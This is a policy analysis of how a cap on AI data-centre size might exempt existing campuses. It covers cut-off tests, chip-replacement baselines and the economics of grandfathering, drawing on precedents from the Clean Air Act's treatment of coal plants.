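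### One campus with six halls

Many large campuses open in stages, so part of a site may be running before the rest is built. Suppose an owner plans six data halls, each with 200 megawatts of IT power. Two are running, one is an empty shell, and three have all their permits but no foundations. The table shows how the American texts would treat each part.

| Text | Two running halls | One shell | Three permitted halls |
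|---|---|---|---|
| Federal moratorium bill | Keep running, no upgrading | Work stops | Cannot start |
| New York's order | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| New York's bill, A11560 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt only if part of the same project |
| Maine's L.D. 307 | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| 1971 rule for coal boilers | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt only if the owner has signed a building contract |

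New York's order and Maine's bill block new permits, so they have little effect on an owner who already has every permit needed. If Article 111's in-use test were applied to halls, it would protect only the two that are running.

Now suppose that a facility cap of 500 megawatts takes effect, and that lawmakers can choose which event makes a hall count as existing.

| Cut-off event | Halls that count | Existing size |
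|---|---|---|
| Owner announced the project | Six, plus any later phases in the announcement | 1,200 MW or more |
| Regulator issued the permit | Six | 1,200 MW |
| Builder broke ground | Three, or six if the campus counts as one project | 600 or 1,200 MW |
| Utility connected the power | Two, or more if the site's connection already serves the other halls | 400 MW or more |
| Chips were running | Two | 400 MW |

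Under a test based on running chips, the campus is below the cap on the cut-off day, so it isn't exempt. Its owner may fill only half the shell, which brings the campus to the 500-megawatt limit. Under a permit test, the same campus is exempt at 1,200 megawatts, 800 of which did not exist when the law passed.

Whether the exemption covers single halls or whole campuses matters as much as which event makes them count as existing. EPA applied the coal standards boiler by boiler, so building one boiler did not exempt the next. If a facility cap treated the whole campus as one source, breaking ground on the first hall of a six-hall campus could exempt all six. Deciding the exemption hall by hall avoids this, even if the cap itself applies to the whole campus.

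An announcement is the worst test of whether a campus exists, because it costs almost nothing and a developer can announce a campus of any size. Permits are better, but a developer can collect more than it intends to use. Satellite images can show that construction has begun, but if that were enough, a developer could secure the right to a hall costing billions by pouring a cheap foundation. Power and running chips show that a hall exists.

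An owner could also game a test based on running chips by borrowing accelerators from smaller sites, running them in the building shell on the cut-off day, and returning them the following week. Averaging metered power over the several months before the cut-off, much as EPA averages past emissions to set a baseline, would make this expensive.

A site can also be running without permission. Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, reported that Mississippi had given xAI's data centre in Southaven a permit to generate its own power, after accusations that it was already doing so in violation of federal law. A test based only on whether chips are running would reward a developer who switched them on first and applied for permits later. Drafters could require that the site was operating lawfully on the cut-off date.

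### Building before the air permit

EPA has been widening the gap between breaking ground and getting a permit. Its New Source Review rules forbid an owner to "begin actual construction" of a major source before getting a permit. In September 2025 it issued guidance narrowing this ban to the parts of a project that emit pollution. According to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, developers may build the "core and shell", including foundations, structural steel and outside walls. They still may not install emitting equipment, its foundations or its piping. EPA (2026) proposed in May to write a similar rule into its regulations, naming cement pads and wiring as examples. As of that September, Harder still described this as a proposal.

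At a coal plant, the boiler produces the emissions, and the building exists mainly to house it. At a data centre, only the gas turbines and backup generators produce emissions, so a developer could finish the shell of every hall while the air permit was pending.

Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) notes that the proposal would not change the requirements for emitting equipment. But the NRDC Action Fund's campaign letter *Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air* argues that regulators will find it very hard to refuse a permit once a developer has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a building. A developer who builds early formally accepts the risk of refusal. However, Maine's governor gave up a statewide moratorium for a project that had not even started construction, which suggests the campaigners are right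 that regulators would be under pressure to approve.

The choice of test matters for a facility cap even though air permits have nothing to do with computing. A building shell without an air permit can qualify if the test is whether the owner has broken ground. If a permit is required, an owner may have several finished shells that don't qualify, and will lobby hard to have them included.

### The rush to qualify

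The seven and a half months between the 1970 Act and the first cut-off were too short for a utility to start a coal plant from scratch, but an AI developer can do much more in that time. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus grew from 206 megawatts of IT power in March 2026 to 824 in late November. Work on the added halls must have started well before March, but under a test based on running chips, eight months' warning would have let the developer quadruple the size of the exempt campus.

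A campus built from scratch takes longer, about 24 months from approval to first operation by Carnegie's estimate. But legislation is slow too, and if a cap took two years to go from first serious draft to taking effect, a developer who got approval at the start could have halls running by then. Even if no developer rushed to build, a later cut-off would exempt more campuses, since at least three more are due to pass 500 megawatts by the end of 2028.

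An exemption would also be worth more to AI developers than it was to utilities, because no later competitor could lawfully match an exempt campus's size. But how many developers rush to qualify also depends on what qualifying costs. Asking to connect to the grid is cheap. According to New York's order, the state's queue held almost 12 gigawatts of data centre requests, more than 8 of which had joined in 2025. The total is more than half the power, cooling included, of all 96 campuses that Epoch AI covers worldwide. A test based on queue position would exempt projects that may never open. By contrast, Epoch AI's cost figures for Abilene imply that a 200-megawatt hall costs roughly $2.3 billion, plus another $5 billion or so for the chips. Few companies would spend that just to secure an exemption, though a company that wanted the hall anyway might well build it sooner.

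Access to electricity is the main limit on a late rush to build. S&P Global quoted Mark McFarland, who runs the power company Talen, as saying that a customer who signs for a gigawatt in 2026 will not begin receiving power until 2028. Developers can avoid the wait by using their own gas turbines, as xAI did. Harder reports that EPA is considering a rule to treat some temporary turbines as mobile equipment, which could make them easier to permit and so make a late rush easier.

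A rush to build before the cut-off could leave the world with more computing in oversized campuses than there would be without the law, at least for a few years. That would be worse than anything that happened at the coal cut-offs, where companies had too little time to build many more plants.

### A cut-off before the announcement

Congress limited the rush to start building before a new standard became final by tying the cut-off, in 1970, to the day EPA proposed the standard. EPA still uses the proposal date. According to the National Association of Manufacturers' *EPA Finalizes Less Stringent Gas-Turbine Emissions Rule*, the latest standard for gas turbines became final in January 2026 but covers turbines whose construction or modification began after 13 December 2024, so a developer who started building one in the summer of 2025 gained no exemption.

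For a facility cap, lawmakers could go further and set the cutoff date some months before anyone announced the plan. They might count only the power a campus was using in an earlier quarter, as shown by its utility's meter readings. Nobody could then qualify by building after the announcement, and a developer who suspected a cap was coming would have had to act months before it was announced.

Such a rule would hurt owners who built in good faith during those months. If the shell in the example was built then, its owner could have spent $2 billion on a hall that it may legally only half fill. This owner has a stronger claim to transition relief than one who started after the announcement, because it had no warning. The relief could be money or extra time rather than a full exemption, which would bring back the problem the early date was meant to solve. The early date would only determine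 who may keep operating above the cap in future, and would not punish anyone for having built.

An early cut-off also has to stay in the bill until it passes. Campaigners are already proposing limits on AI, and each proposal gives developers a reason to build sooner if they expect the final law to exempt whatever is standing when it passes. A bill could set the cut-off at its own date of introduction, but that would deter a rush only if developers believed the date would not be moved later. They would have reason to doubt it after Jay, where a $550 million project that existed only on paper was enough to block a moratorium. The owner of one empty 200-megawatt shell would have about four times as much money at stake.

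## When replacing chips becomes a modification

The buildings on an exempt AI campus may last for decades, but the owner will probably replace most of the chips inside within several years, and the new ones will be several times faster. A facility cap therefore needs its own version of the modification rule to set how much an owner may replace before the campus loses its exemption.

### What fails and what owners replace

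Large clusters of accelerators break down often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs that stopped unexpectedly 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions, most often the GPUs' own memory. The paper predicts a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. Operators can keep some GPUs on standby to take over when others fail. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) estimates, based on a study of Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs, that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity.

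Few of these failures destroy a chip. Sometimes restarting the job on the same machines is enough. According to *Leto* (2026), this resolved 23 percent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a smaller study of 256 GPUs. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that people often count Meta's interruptions as dead chips, which gives a failure rate of about 9 percent a year. On Delta, staff replaced only 0.36 percent of A100 cards a year and 0.82 percent of the newer H100s. The H100 rate reflects only two replacements, so it is very uncertain.

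*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher hardware failure rates at IBM, 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Even the low end is almost 30 times Delta's H100 rate. The two rates probably count different things, since a failed cable or disk is also a hardware failure. An owner asking permission to replace broken equipment would have an incentive to quote the higher one.

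Owners mostly replace accelerators because better ones come out. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years. Companies spread the cost over a somewhat longer period in their accounts. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) reports that Meta uses 5.5 years for servers and network equipment, and that Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the faster pace of technology. The investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is more realistic, according to the National Law Review.

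Chips can earn money for longer than that. Zeoli reports that six-year-old A100s still rent for at least $1.02 an hour and cost about $0.40 an hour to run, and that Google and Microsoft retired older chip models from their clouds after seven to nine years.

| Part of the campus | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Accelerators that break | Under 1 percent of cards a year on Delta |
| Accelerators for frontier training | About 4 years after release |
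| Accelerators for any paid work | 7 to 9 years after release |
| Network links | Often renewed with the accelerators |
| Building shell | About 20 years in company accounts |

The figure for shells comes from Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026). A shell can outlast several generations of chips, but the equipment inside it may not. Nvidia's next rack, Vera Rubin, draws about 190 to 230 kilowatts, roughly twice as much as today's standard Nvidia rack, according to 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*. Hashrate Index expects a 600-kilowatt rack in late 2027. An owner who installs those racks in an old hall will have to rebuild much of its wiring and cooling. Inspectors inside the hall would almost certainly notice this work, but it may not be visible from outside.

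### How fast chips improve

Published estimates of the yearly gain in computing per watt differ, even within one institute. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives 40 percent a year but also a doubling every 2.7 years, which is 29 percent a year. The 40 percent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which gave a doubling time of two years. In the overview's comparison of two Nvidia chips, the B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100 from 2020, a gain of 32 percent a year.

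For whole systems, which matter more for a campus, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing per watt rose 34 percent a year, almost all of it from better chips. More recently, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing grew about fourfold each year, which implies a similar annual gain of about a third. Growth in the records for single campuses implies a little over 40 percent. The best single estimate is probably 34 percent, with a plausible range of 29 to 43.

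Computing per chip has grown faster, by about 60 percent a year since 2015, because each new chip also tends to draw more power.

The gain can be much larger for particular work. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compares early results for Nvidia's Rubin with those for its previous generation, Blackwell, on answering users' requests with an existing model. Per megawatt, Rubin produced about twice as much text at ordinary speeds and about four times as much at high speeds. Nvidia advertises gains of up to 30 times on a different model in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. A regulator who relied on manufacturers' headline figures would judge a campus's size very differently from one who used the chips' peak speed.

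### One campus over five years

A hypothetical campus has 1,000 megawatts of IT power and 500,000 accelerators with the combined capacity of 1.2 million H100s. That is about as much computing per megawatt as today's large Nvidia campuses have. The chips are busy 60 percent of the time and run at peak speed when busy, so they perform about 2.3 × 10^28 operations a year. Lawmakers then cap campuses at 500 megawatts but exempt this one as long as it does not grow beyond its baseline.

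The table shows what happens if the owner waits five years and then refits the whole campus with the newest chips. It assumes that computing per watt rises 34 percent a year, that computing per chip rises 60 percent a year, and that the chips stay busy 60 percent of the time unless the baseline prevents it.

| What the baseline limits | IT power (MW) | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Operations a year |
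|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the cut-off | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1.2 million | 2.3 × 10^28 |
| Power drawn | 1,000 | 206,000 | 5.2 million | 9.8 × 10^28 |
| Number of chips | 2,430 | 500,000 | 12.6 million | 2.4 × 10^29 |
| Installed computing capacity | 230 | 48,000 | 1.2 million | 2.3 × 10^28 |
| Computation per year | No limit | No limit | No limit | 2.3 × 10^28 |

If the baseline is measured in power, the campus's computing capacity grows 4.3-fold in five years with the same buildings, chillers and power draw. If efficiency rose 40 percent a year instead, capacity would grow 5.4-fold, and the plausible range is 3.6 to 6. These figures assume that every chip is new in year five. If the owner replaced a fifth of the chips each year, their ages would be mixed by then, and capacity would have grown only 2.6-fold.

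A power baseline would give the owner of an exempt campus a reason to scrap old chips early. Elsewhere, a company can keep its old chips running and put new ones in another building. On an exempt campus, power is limited, so every old chip takes up power that a new one could use better. The Clean Air Act exemption, by contrast, encouraged owners to keep old boilers.

The owner could also fit more chips into the same megawatts. NVIDIA says its power-management technology allows up to 40 percent more GPUs within the same power budget. If the baseline covers the whole facility's power, using less for cooling would also leave more for chips, since Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use only about 40 percent of an AI data centre's electricity. Suppose cooling and other overhead add 30 percent to the example's 1,000 megawatts of IT power, for a total of 1,300 megawatts. If the owner cuts that overhead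 to 15 percent, the campus can run 1,130 megawatts of IT equipment within the same total.

Counting chips is the loosest of the three baselines that restrict equipment, though it sounds stricter than metering power. It would allow more than ten times the original capacity, and in practice only the grid connection would limit the owner. It would also reward manufacturers for joining several processors into one large package and selling it as a single chip.

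A baseline of installed capacity holds the campus's computing at its original level, but it fits badly with a cap in megawatts. With chips from year five, anyone could lawfully build a 500-megawatt campus with the capacity of 2.6 million H100s, more than twice what the exempt campus may have. The exempt campus would need only 230 megawatts after its refit and would no longer exceed the cap. Lawmakers who want to limit computing should write both the cap and the baseline in units of computing capacity.

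### Speed or yearly total

Of the last two baselines, installed capacity corresponds to the hourly test for power plants and computation per year to the annual test.

If the only limit were on yearly computing, the owner could install 5.2 million H100-equivalents and do the same amount of computing as before in about 51 days instead of a year, as long as the chips sat idle the rest of the time. If the cap is meant to prevent one site from training a very powerful model quickly, a yearly limit does little to help.

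A capacity limit has the opposite gap, because the owner can get more computing per year from the same chips by keeping them busier or recovering faster from failures. When one GPU fails in ordinary large-scale training, the others stop. Salpekar and colleagues divided the GPUs into groups so that the healthy groups could continue when another failed. They estimate that at about 100,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent. At that scale, a campus that adopted the method would get about 1.8 times as much training from the same chips. Only a limit on yearly computing would count that increase, as with the repaired boiler that could run for more hours.

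Even so, capacity is the better main test. Inspectors can determine it on any day from a list of the equipment. A yearly test requires a forecast before each project and a choice of past years to compare it with, and EPA and the utilities argued over both. Lawmakers could add a limit on the yearly total if they also want to stop owners from running old chips harder.

### Four hard cases

The table shows whether each baseline would register some common changes.

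| Change | Power | Number of chips | Installed capacity | Computation per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model replaces a failed chip | Slightly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Faster links between halls | Barely | No | No | If chips wait less |
| Sale to a new owner | No | No | No | No |
| More efficient software | No | No | No | If chips wait less |

Replacing a failed chip with an identical one should never count as a modification, but after a few years the manufacturer may no longer make that model. Suppose the owner of the example campus replaces 0.82 percent of the chips each year, the rate for H100s on Delta, and always installs the newest model. Capacity would rise about 17 percent in five years without any deliberate upgrade. It could rise even faster if old and new chips don't work together in one rack, because a single failure might then justify replacing all 72 GPUs.

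The owner could avoid this by storing spares before production ends. At the same rate, five years' worth is about 20,000 cards, or 4 percent of the campus. The owner could also use other operators' retired chips. If neither is available, the regulator could allow a newer chip but require the owner to switch off enough old ones to keep total capacity unchanged. Standby chips should count towards that total, because otherwise an owner could label 20 percent of the campus's chips as spares and switch them on later.

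Faster network equipment adds no computing capacity but can make a larger training run practical. Rubin doubles each GPU's bandwidth to other racks, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). At Meta, messages between GPUs in different buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so Salpekar and colleagues keep the most time-sensitive traffic inside one building.

If the cap already treats the campus as one facility, the owner should be free to improve the links between its halls. But a link built for joint training with another campus should count as an enlargement, even if neither site adds a chip, because two sites that train together do what the cap is meant to prevent. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects that developers could connect several distant data centres by fibre and train one model across them.

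Selling a boiler does not end its exemption from the performance standards. A practical reason to follow that precedent is that lenders finance many chips with loans secured on the chips. If a change of owner ended the exemption, a campus seized after a default would be worth much less to the lender, who would therefore charge more for the loan from the start. The greater risk is that a buyer who already owns the exempt campus next door asks to merge the two baselines, which would let it move both sites' computing into one place. The regulator could allow the sale but keep the limits separate.

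Better software can improve a campus far more than new chips do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At the eight-month rate, developers would need about 180 times less computing for the same result after five years. Such a long extrapolation is unreliable, but even a tenth of that gain would exceed what any of the three equipment baselines allows.

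Treating new software as a modification would still be a mistake. Software improvements often come from research done elsewhere, and they benefit every campus, exempt or not. An inspector in a data hall is also unlikely to notice them. Lawmakers could instead lower the cap and the baselines on a schedule, though offsetting a halving every eight months would require cuts of 65 percent a year. Scher and colleagues address the problem separately in their draft treaty, by restricting research that would advance frontier AI.

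### Three rules for replacement

The simplest rule would forbid the owner from installing any new accelerators. Inspectors would record every accelerator's serial number at the cut-off and later check that no others had appeared. Companies already keep some of the necessary records. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), for instance, describes how Meta tracks how often it swaps hardware.

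How quickly a ban on replacing chips would shrink a campus depends on which failure rate is right. At Delta's H100 rate, 96 percent of the chips would remain after five years. If 2 percent failed permanently each month, only 30 percent would remain. The ban must therefore specify whether vendors may repair chips. It must also allow replacement of ordinary parts such as disks and cables, or a failed cable could permanently disable a server full of working GPUs.

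The ban would also waste a lot of electricity. In year five, the old chips would still draw close to 1,000 megawatts for work that new ones could do with 230. An owner who can't replace chips will keep using the old ones as long as they cover their running costs, as utilities did with old boilers. The ban therefore suits an exemption that ends after a few years much better than a permanent one.

Another option is to allow replacement up to a share of the campus's value, like EPA's 20 percent rule of 2003. Inspectors would need invoices, leases and company accounts. This rule would be the worst of the three because computing gets cheaper so fast. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, the example campus cost about $38 billion, including about $26 billion for chips and other computing equipment. A 20 percent allowance would be $7.6 billion. Epoch AI's overview says that computing per dollar doubles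 about every 2.5 years, so in year five that money would buy the capacity of 1.4 million H100s, more than the whole campus had originally. If the owner removed just enough old chips to stay within 1,000 megawatts, the campus would grow from 1.2 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents in a single replacement that the rule would treat as routine. Unless the law limited the total over several years, the owner could do the same again the following year.

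Changing the definition of value doesn't fix the rule. With book value, the allowance would depend on the owner's depreciation schedule. After four years, chips that cost $26 billion would be worth $7.1 billion on Meta's 5.5-year schedule, $5.2 billion on a five-year schedule and nothing on a three-year one. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026) discusses replacement value, the cost of buying the same computing capability today. Replacement value works better, because 20 percent of it buys 20 percent of the chips' capacity, but it would be easier to limit capacity directly. Amazon and Google also design their own chips, so an inspector might have to rely on the company's own figures for what they cost.

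The best of the three rules is a campus-wide ceiling on installed computing capacity, which works like a plantwide emissions limit. The owner may replace anything as long as total capacity stays at or below the baseline, and can save electricity by installing more efficient chips.

A ceiling requires more access than the other two rules because inspectors must be able to enter the halls, count the accelerators and confirm their models. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to verify how chips are used, and hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later reduce the number of inspections. The U.S. Senate moratorium bill would provide some of the necessary powers by letting the energy secretary issue subpoenas and conduct inspections.

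The ceiling could fail if its unit, the H100-equivalent, counts only peak arithmetic speed. Memory and the links between chips also matter, especially for AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. An owner could therefore stay below the ceiling and still run many more agents. This matters less if the cap is meant to limit training, but the regulator should be able to revise the unit without reopening the exemption.

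An owner might also install faster chips, limit their speed with software and remove the limit later. Counting each chip at its full rated speed would prevent this. Undeclared chips are harder to find, but electricity meters can help. After a full refit in year five, the example campus should draw at most about 230 megawatts of IT power. If the meter still showed 1,000 megawatts, the owner would probably be running several times as many chips as it had declared.

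## Whether existing AI campuses should be exempt: the arguments

If lawmakers don't exempt existing campuses, they don't need to decide which campuses count as existing or which chips their owners may replace. An exemption is one form of transition relief. Others include delaying the cap and paying the owners. According to Huber's *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (2011), the term comes from scholarship on tax changes and now covers any policy that compensates people for a change in the law. Most research on transition relief concerns taxes, zoning, takings and pollution, so the following arguments apply it to AI campuses by inference.

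### Reliance on the old rules

The usual argument for exempting existing campuses is fairness. Suppose an owner spent $38 billion on a 1,000-megawatt campus when no law limited its size. A cap of 500 megawatts would make half of it illegal. Stavins grants that exempting existing plants seems fair for this reason, but points out that it hardly seems fair to the firms that face the stricter rule. Newcomers would have a stronger complaint under a facility cap than under the Clean Air Act, because they could not comply by spending more.

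In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about what the government will do is in many respects like any other uncertainty. Nobody compensates the owner of a data centre when a rival releases a better chip. In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) added that arguments from reliance are circular, because investors can reasonably expect relief only if governments usually give it. Investors' expectations therefore cannot settle what the government should do.

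Kaplow compares relief from new rules to government aid after floods. People who expect the government to cover half of their losses build too much on flood plains, because they ignore the half that someone else will pay. Similarly, a developer who expects to keep any campus already standing when a cap takes effect has less reason to build smaller ones. Kaplow prefers insurance for people who cannot bear the risk, and large companies with many shareholders can usually bear it themselves.

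This argument assumes that the new law is a good one. Kaplow states this assumption explicitly and says that relief from a harmful reform is useful because it limits the damage. Much of any dispute about exempting AI campuses would therefore be about the cap itself, since someone who thinks large campuses are harmless has good reason to want a generous exemption.

Owners can also argue that governments sometimes abuse their power, which is a better argument than reliance. Kaplow accepts that this worry is stronger when a law singles out the property of a few people, and a cap of 1,000 megawatts of IT power would currently affect only New Carlisle. He also warns that a government that seizes capital will deter investors for a long time. But he distinguishes this from seizing dangerous assets, because it is good to discourage people from acquiring those. A cap would look more like regulation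 than expropriation if the evidence of danger was good and lawmakers chose the threshold for a reason unrelated to who owned the campus.

### Owners who foresaw a cap

An investor who foresees a possible cap can factor it into the decision to build. Suppose the owner of the $38 billion campus thought there was a 10 percent chance of a cap that would destroy half of its value. The expected loss was $1.9 billion, and the owner built anyway because the likely profits were larger. If the government then imposes the cap and compensates the owner, it pays for a risk the owner had already accepted in return for those profits.

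By late 2026 developers had plenty of warning that governments might restrict large AI facilities. Scher and colleagues mention that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A federal moratorium bill and New York's executive order followed in 2026. None of these was a cap on facility size, and an owner could honestly have thought a cap at any particular level unlikely. On Kaplow's reasoning this makes little difference, because the investor should have allowed for the risk of a cap according to how likely it seemed.

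Kaplow discusses Fisch's (1997) rival view that the law should protect people who relied on long-settled rules that seemed very unlikely to change. He doubts that anyone could apply this test, since the chance of a reform always rises before the reform happens. Even if a court could apply it, AI developers would do badly because the rules for their industry are new and change every year. Owners who committed their money before anyone seriously proposed limits on AI computing have a better claim to some relief than those who started later, but a permanent exemption is far more than they need to recover their investment.

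Companies that expect a law also change what they do before it takes effect. In *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, Costello and Grainger (2022) study government plans to hand out rights to use resources such as fish, water and carbon. They find that the outcome is worst when companies expect to receive rights in proportion to their past use, which rewards them for using more beforehand. Their alternative, reverse grandfathering, gives fewer rights to those who used more, and leaves larger stocks and higher welfare than ordinary grandfathering or an auction. An exemption for large AI campuses resembles the worst case, since only a developer that has already built above the cap receives one.

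Refusing relief can distort behaviour too. McKinley (2025), a University of Chicago dissertation on fossil fuels, describes how firms run equipment harder when they expect stricter rules to make it worthless. The owner of a campus that must shrink in two years might likewise rush to finish its largest training runs before the deadline. If the chips are already busy most of the time, the owner could do little extra computing, but could still devote the whole campus to a single job. If the cap is meant to prevent such jobs, giving advance notice without interim restrictions could lead to some of them.

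### The cost of converting what already exists

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, makes the best economic case for exemptions. He gives the example of a factory that installed a pollution scrubber five years ago, before a better and cheaper one became available. Anyone building a new factory should install the new scrubber, but replacing the old one may be a waste, because the owner would have to pay for a second scrubber and the public would gain only the improvement over the first.

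In simplified form, leaving the old plant alone is best when

C > (p₀ − p₁) × h

where C is the cost of converting the plant, h is the size of the possible harm, and p₀ and p₁ are its probability before and after conversion. Suppose that a factory without controls does $10 million of expected harm, the old scrubber reduces this to $3 million, and the new one, which costs $4 million, reduces it to $1 million. (These figures are invented.) At an existing factory the new scrubber would cost $4 million and prevent $2 million of harm. At a new factory it would prevent $9 million.

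Half of this reasoning applies poorly to AI campuses. An old scrubber lowers the benefit of a new one because it already removes most of the pollution, whereas a campus above the cap has taken no earlier step that partly achieves the cap's purpose. Shavell says an exemption can still be right where no earlier rule existed, but the argument then depends only on the cost of conversion.

That cost could be lower than it appears, because accelerators, unlike boilers, can be moved. Scrapping half of the $38 billion campus would cost its owner about $19 billion. Moving the surplus chips to another site below the cap would instead require about 500 megawatts of new halls, or roughly $6 billion at Abilene's cost per megawatt, plus the expense of the move. The main obstacle is electricity, since a new site may wait two years for a grid connection. That is a good reason to give the owner time, but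 not a permanent exemption.

The cost of bringing an existing campus under the cap also falls when its chips need replacing, because the owner must buy new ones anyway and can install half of them elsewhere. Shavell makes a similar point about power plants. He thinks EPA was wrong to let owners keep the exemption after any modification that did not raise emissions, because modern controls would have been cheap to install during some of those projects.

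Shavell thinks some exemption for coal plants was sensible in 1970 but became harder to justify every year, as old plants cost more to maintain and pollution controls improved. He suggests that a better law than the one Congress passed would have limited the exemption's duration or required evidence for continuing it. Nash and Revesz likewise conclude that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them.

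Shavell also limits his argument to durable investments. A company that inspects its waste tanks for leaks three times a week can switch to five without wasting anything it has already bought, so the law has no reason to exempt it from a stricter inspection rule. An AI campus's halls and chips are durable, but the choice of what to run on them is not. By this reasoning, an owner might deserve an exemption from a rule about the size of its buildings but not from a rule about training runs.

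Shavell and Kaplow disagree partly because Shavell asks how to treat a factory that already exists, while Kaplow asks what companies will build if they know in advance how it will be treated. Shavell replies that Kaplow's conclusion holds when owners must pay for whatever harm they cause, since they then decide whether old equipment is worth replacing. But most regulation, he says, sets standards instead. Under a standard, ignoring the cost of conversion wastes money. But if lawmakers always exempt facilities that are expensive to convert, developers gain by building campuses that way.

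### Getting the law passed

An exemption may also be the only way to pass a law. In 2026, Maine's governor vetoed a data centre moratorium because it lacked an exemption for one unbuilt project. *Grandfathering* (2019) reviews legal, economic and political research on cases from shared property systems to climate negotiations. It finds that favouring existing users can harm sustainability but is sometimes the only way to get the parties to negotiate. It also finds that users who expect an exemption have no reason to cut back before the rules take effect.

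Kaplow replies that relief can overcome opposition to bad laws as easily as to good ones, because legislators tend to compensate the losers who have influence. He also argues that relief makes special privileges more attractive, because a company that expects compensation for losing one will spend more to obtain it.

An exemption can turn opponents of a rule into supporters. Stavins explains that a rule restricting output can raise prices and so increase the profits of existing firms, but those profits last only if new firms stay out. A law could forbid new firms from entering, he writes, but legislators usually find it more feasible to make entry expensive, as the Clean Air Act did. A facility cap would forbid any new site above the limit. The owners of exempt campuses might therefore defend the cap for years, which would make it more durable, while fighting any attempt to end their exemption.

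Stavins notes that strict rules for new plants put the burden on owners who have yet to appear, and who therefore do little lobbying. With AI, unlike coal, many of the future owners are already known. Under a cap of 500 megawatts, the exemption would please the owners of four large campuses. Meta has no site of that size running but plans a much larger one. The cap would stop Meta from building it, but its competitors would keep their large campuses. Microsoft would be on both sides, with an exempt campus in Atlanta and a planned one in Wisconsin. An exemption would win over some powerful companies but give others an additional reason to oppose the cap, so it might not make the law easier to pass.

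### The argument from precedent

The coal plants suggest a further argument, this time against exemptions. It can be set out in four steps:

1. The Clean Air Act exemption kept old coal plants running longer.
2. It did so because new plants bore costs that old ones escaped, the exemption had no closing date, and owners could keep replacing worn-out parts.
3. An exempt AI campus would have the same advantages.
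4. Therefore an exempt AI campus would also outlast the reason for exempting it.

Research on coal plants supports the claim that the exemption kept them running longer, as well as much of the explanation for this effect. The comparison with AI campuses and the conclusion drawn from it are inferences.

The exemption probably kept plants open, though the estimate that it cut their yearly chance of closing by 60 percent is uncertain. The price of gas also affected whether they closed.

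The explanation in the second step is plausible but harder to confirm. The claim about costs fits the fact that the exempt plants' advantage faded once gas became cheap. Nash and Revesz argue that letting owners modernise old plants without meeting the new standards strengthens the incentive to keep them. Nobody can test the effect of a closing date within the same programme, because none of the exempt plants had one. But most European plants with a fixed number of operating hours closed, and a boiler that its owner may not rebuild will eventually fail, whatever its cost advantage. The exemption could probably last for decades only because it neither capped plants' hours nor barred owners from rebuilding them.

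### Chips that age in years

The most obvious objection to the comparison is that AI chips last only a few years, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, so an exemption for them might expire on its own before anyone had to argue for ending it. Stavins expects exemptions to do the most harm where equipment ages slowly, so they would seem to do little harm in AI.

But his two examples of slow ageing are power plants and buildings, and an AI campus is a set of buildings with a power supply. An exemption for particular chips will fade as they fail or become too expensive to run. If the exemption covers the site instead, the owner can keep replacing the chips indefinitely, and their short life becomes a disadvantage for everyone else. A coal plant's owner who rebuilt one component at a time ended up with roughly the same plant, but a campus with a fixed power limit would have over four times its original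 computing capacity after a single refit in year five.

The short life of chips also weakens the owner's claim to relief. An exemption is meant to let an owner recover money it spent under the old rules. Meta depreciates its servers over 5.5 years, so servers bought in December 2026 would be fully depreciated by the middle of 2032. An exemption that continued after that would mostly protect purchases made since the cap began. Companies commonly depreciate the halls over a longer period, about 20 years. But a hall would still have some value if the site had to shrink, because the owner could use the part below the cap and another business might want the rest of the power connection.

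### A ban instead of a higher price

A utility that lost its old coal plant could build a new one with a scrubber. The exemption was therefore worth at most the cost of that replacement, because no sensible owner would spend more than that to keep an old plant.

There is no such ceiling under a facility cap. Nobody can build a replacement of the same size, so the owner will keep the exempt campus for as long as it earns more than it costs to run and refit. In this respect, the coal precedent probably understates how long an exempt campus would last. Kaplow notes that if a product ban applies only to new manufacturers, existing ones may end up better off than before, because the ban protects them from competition.

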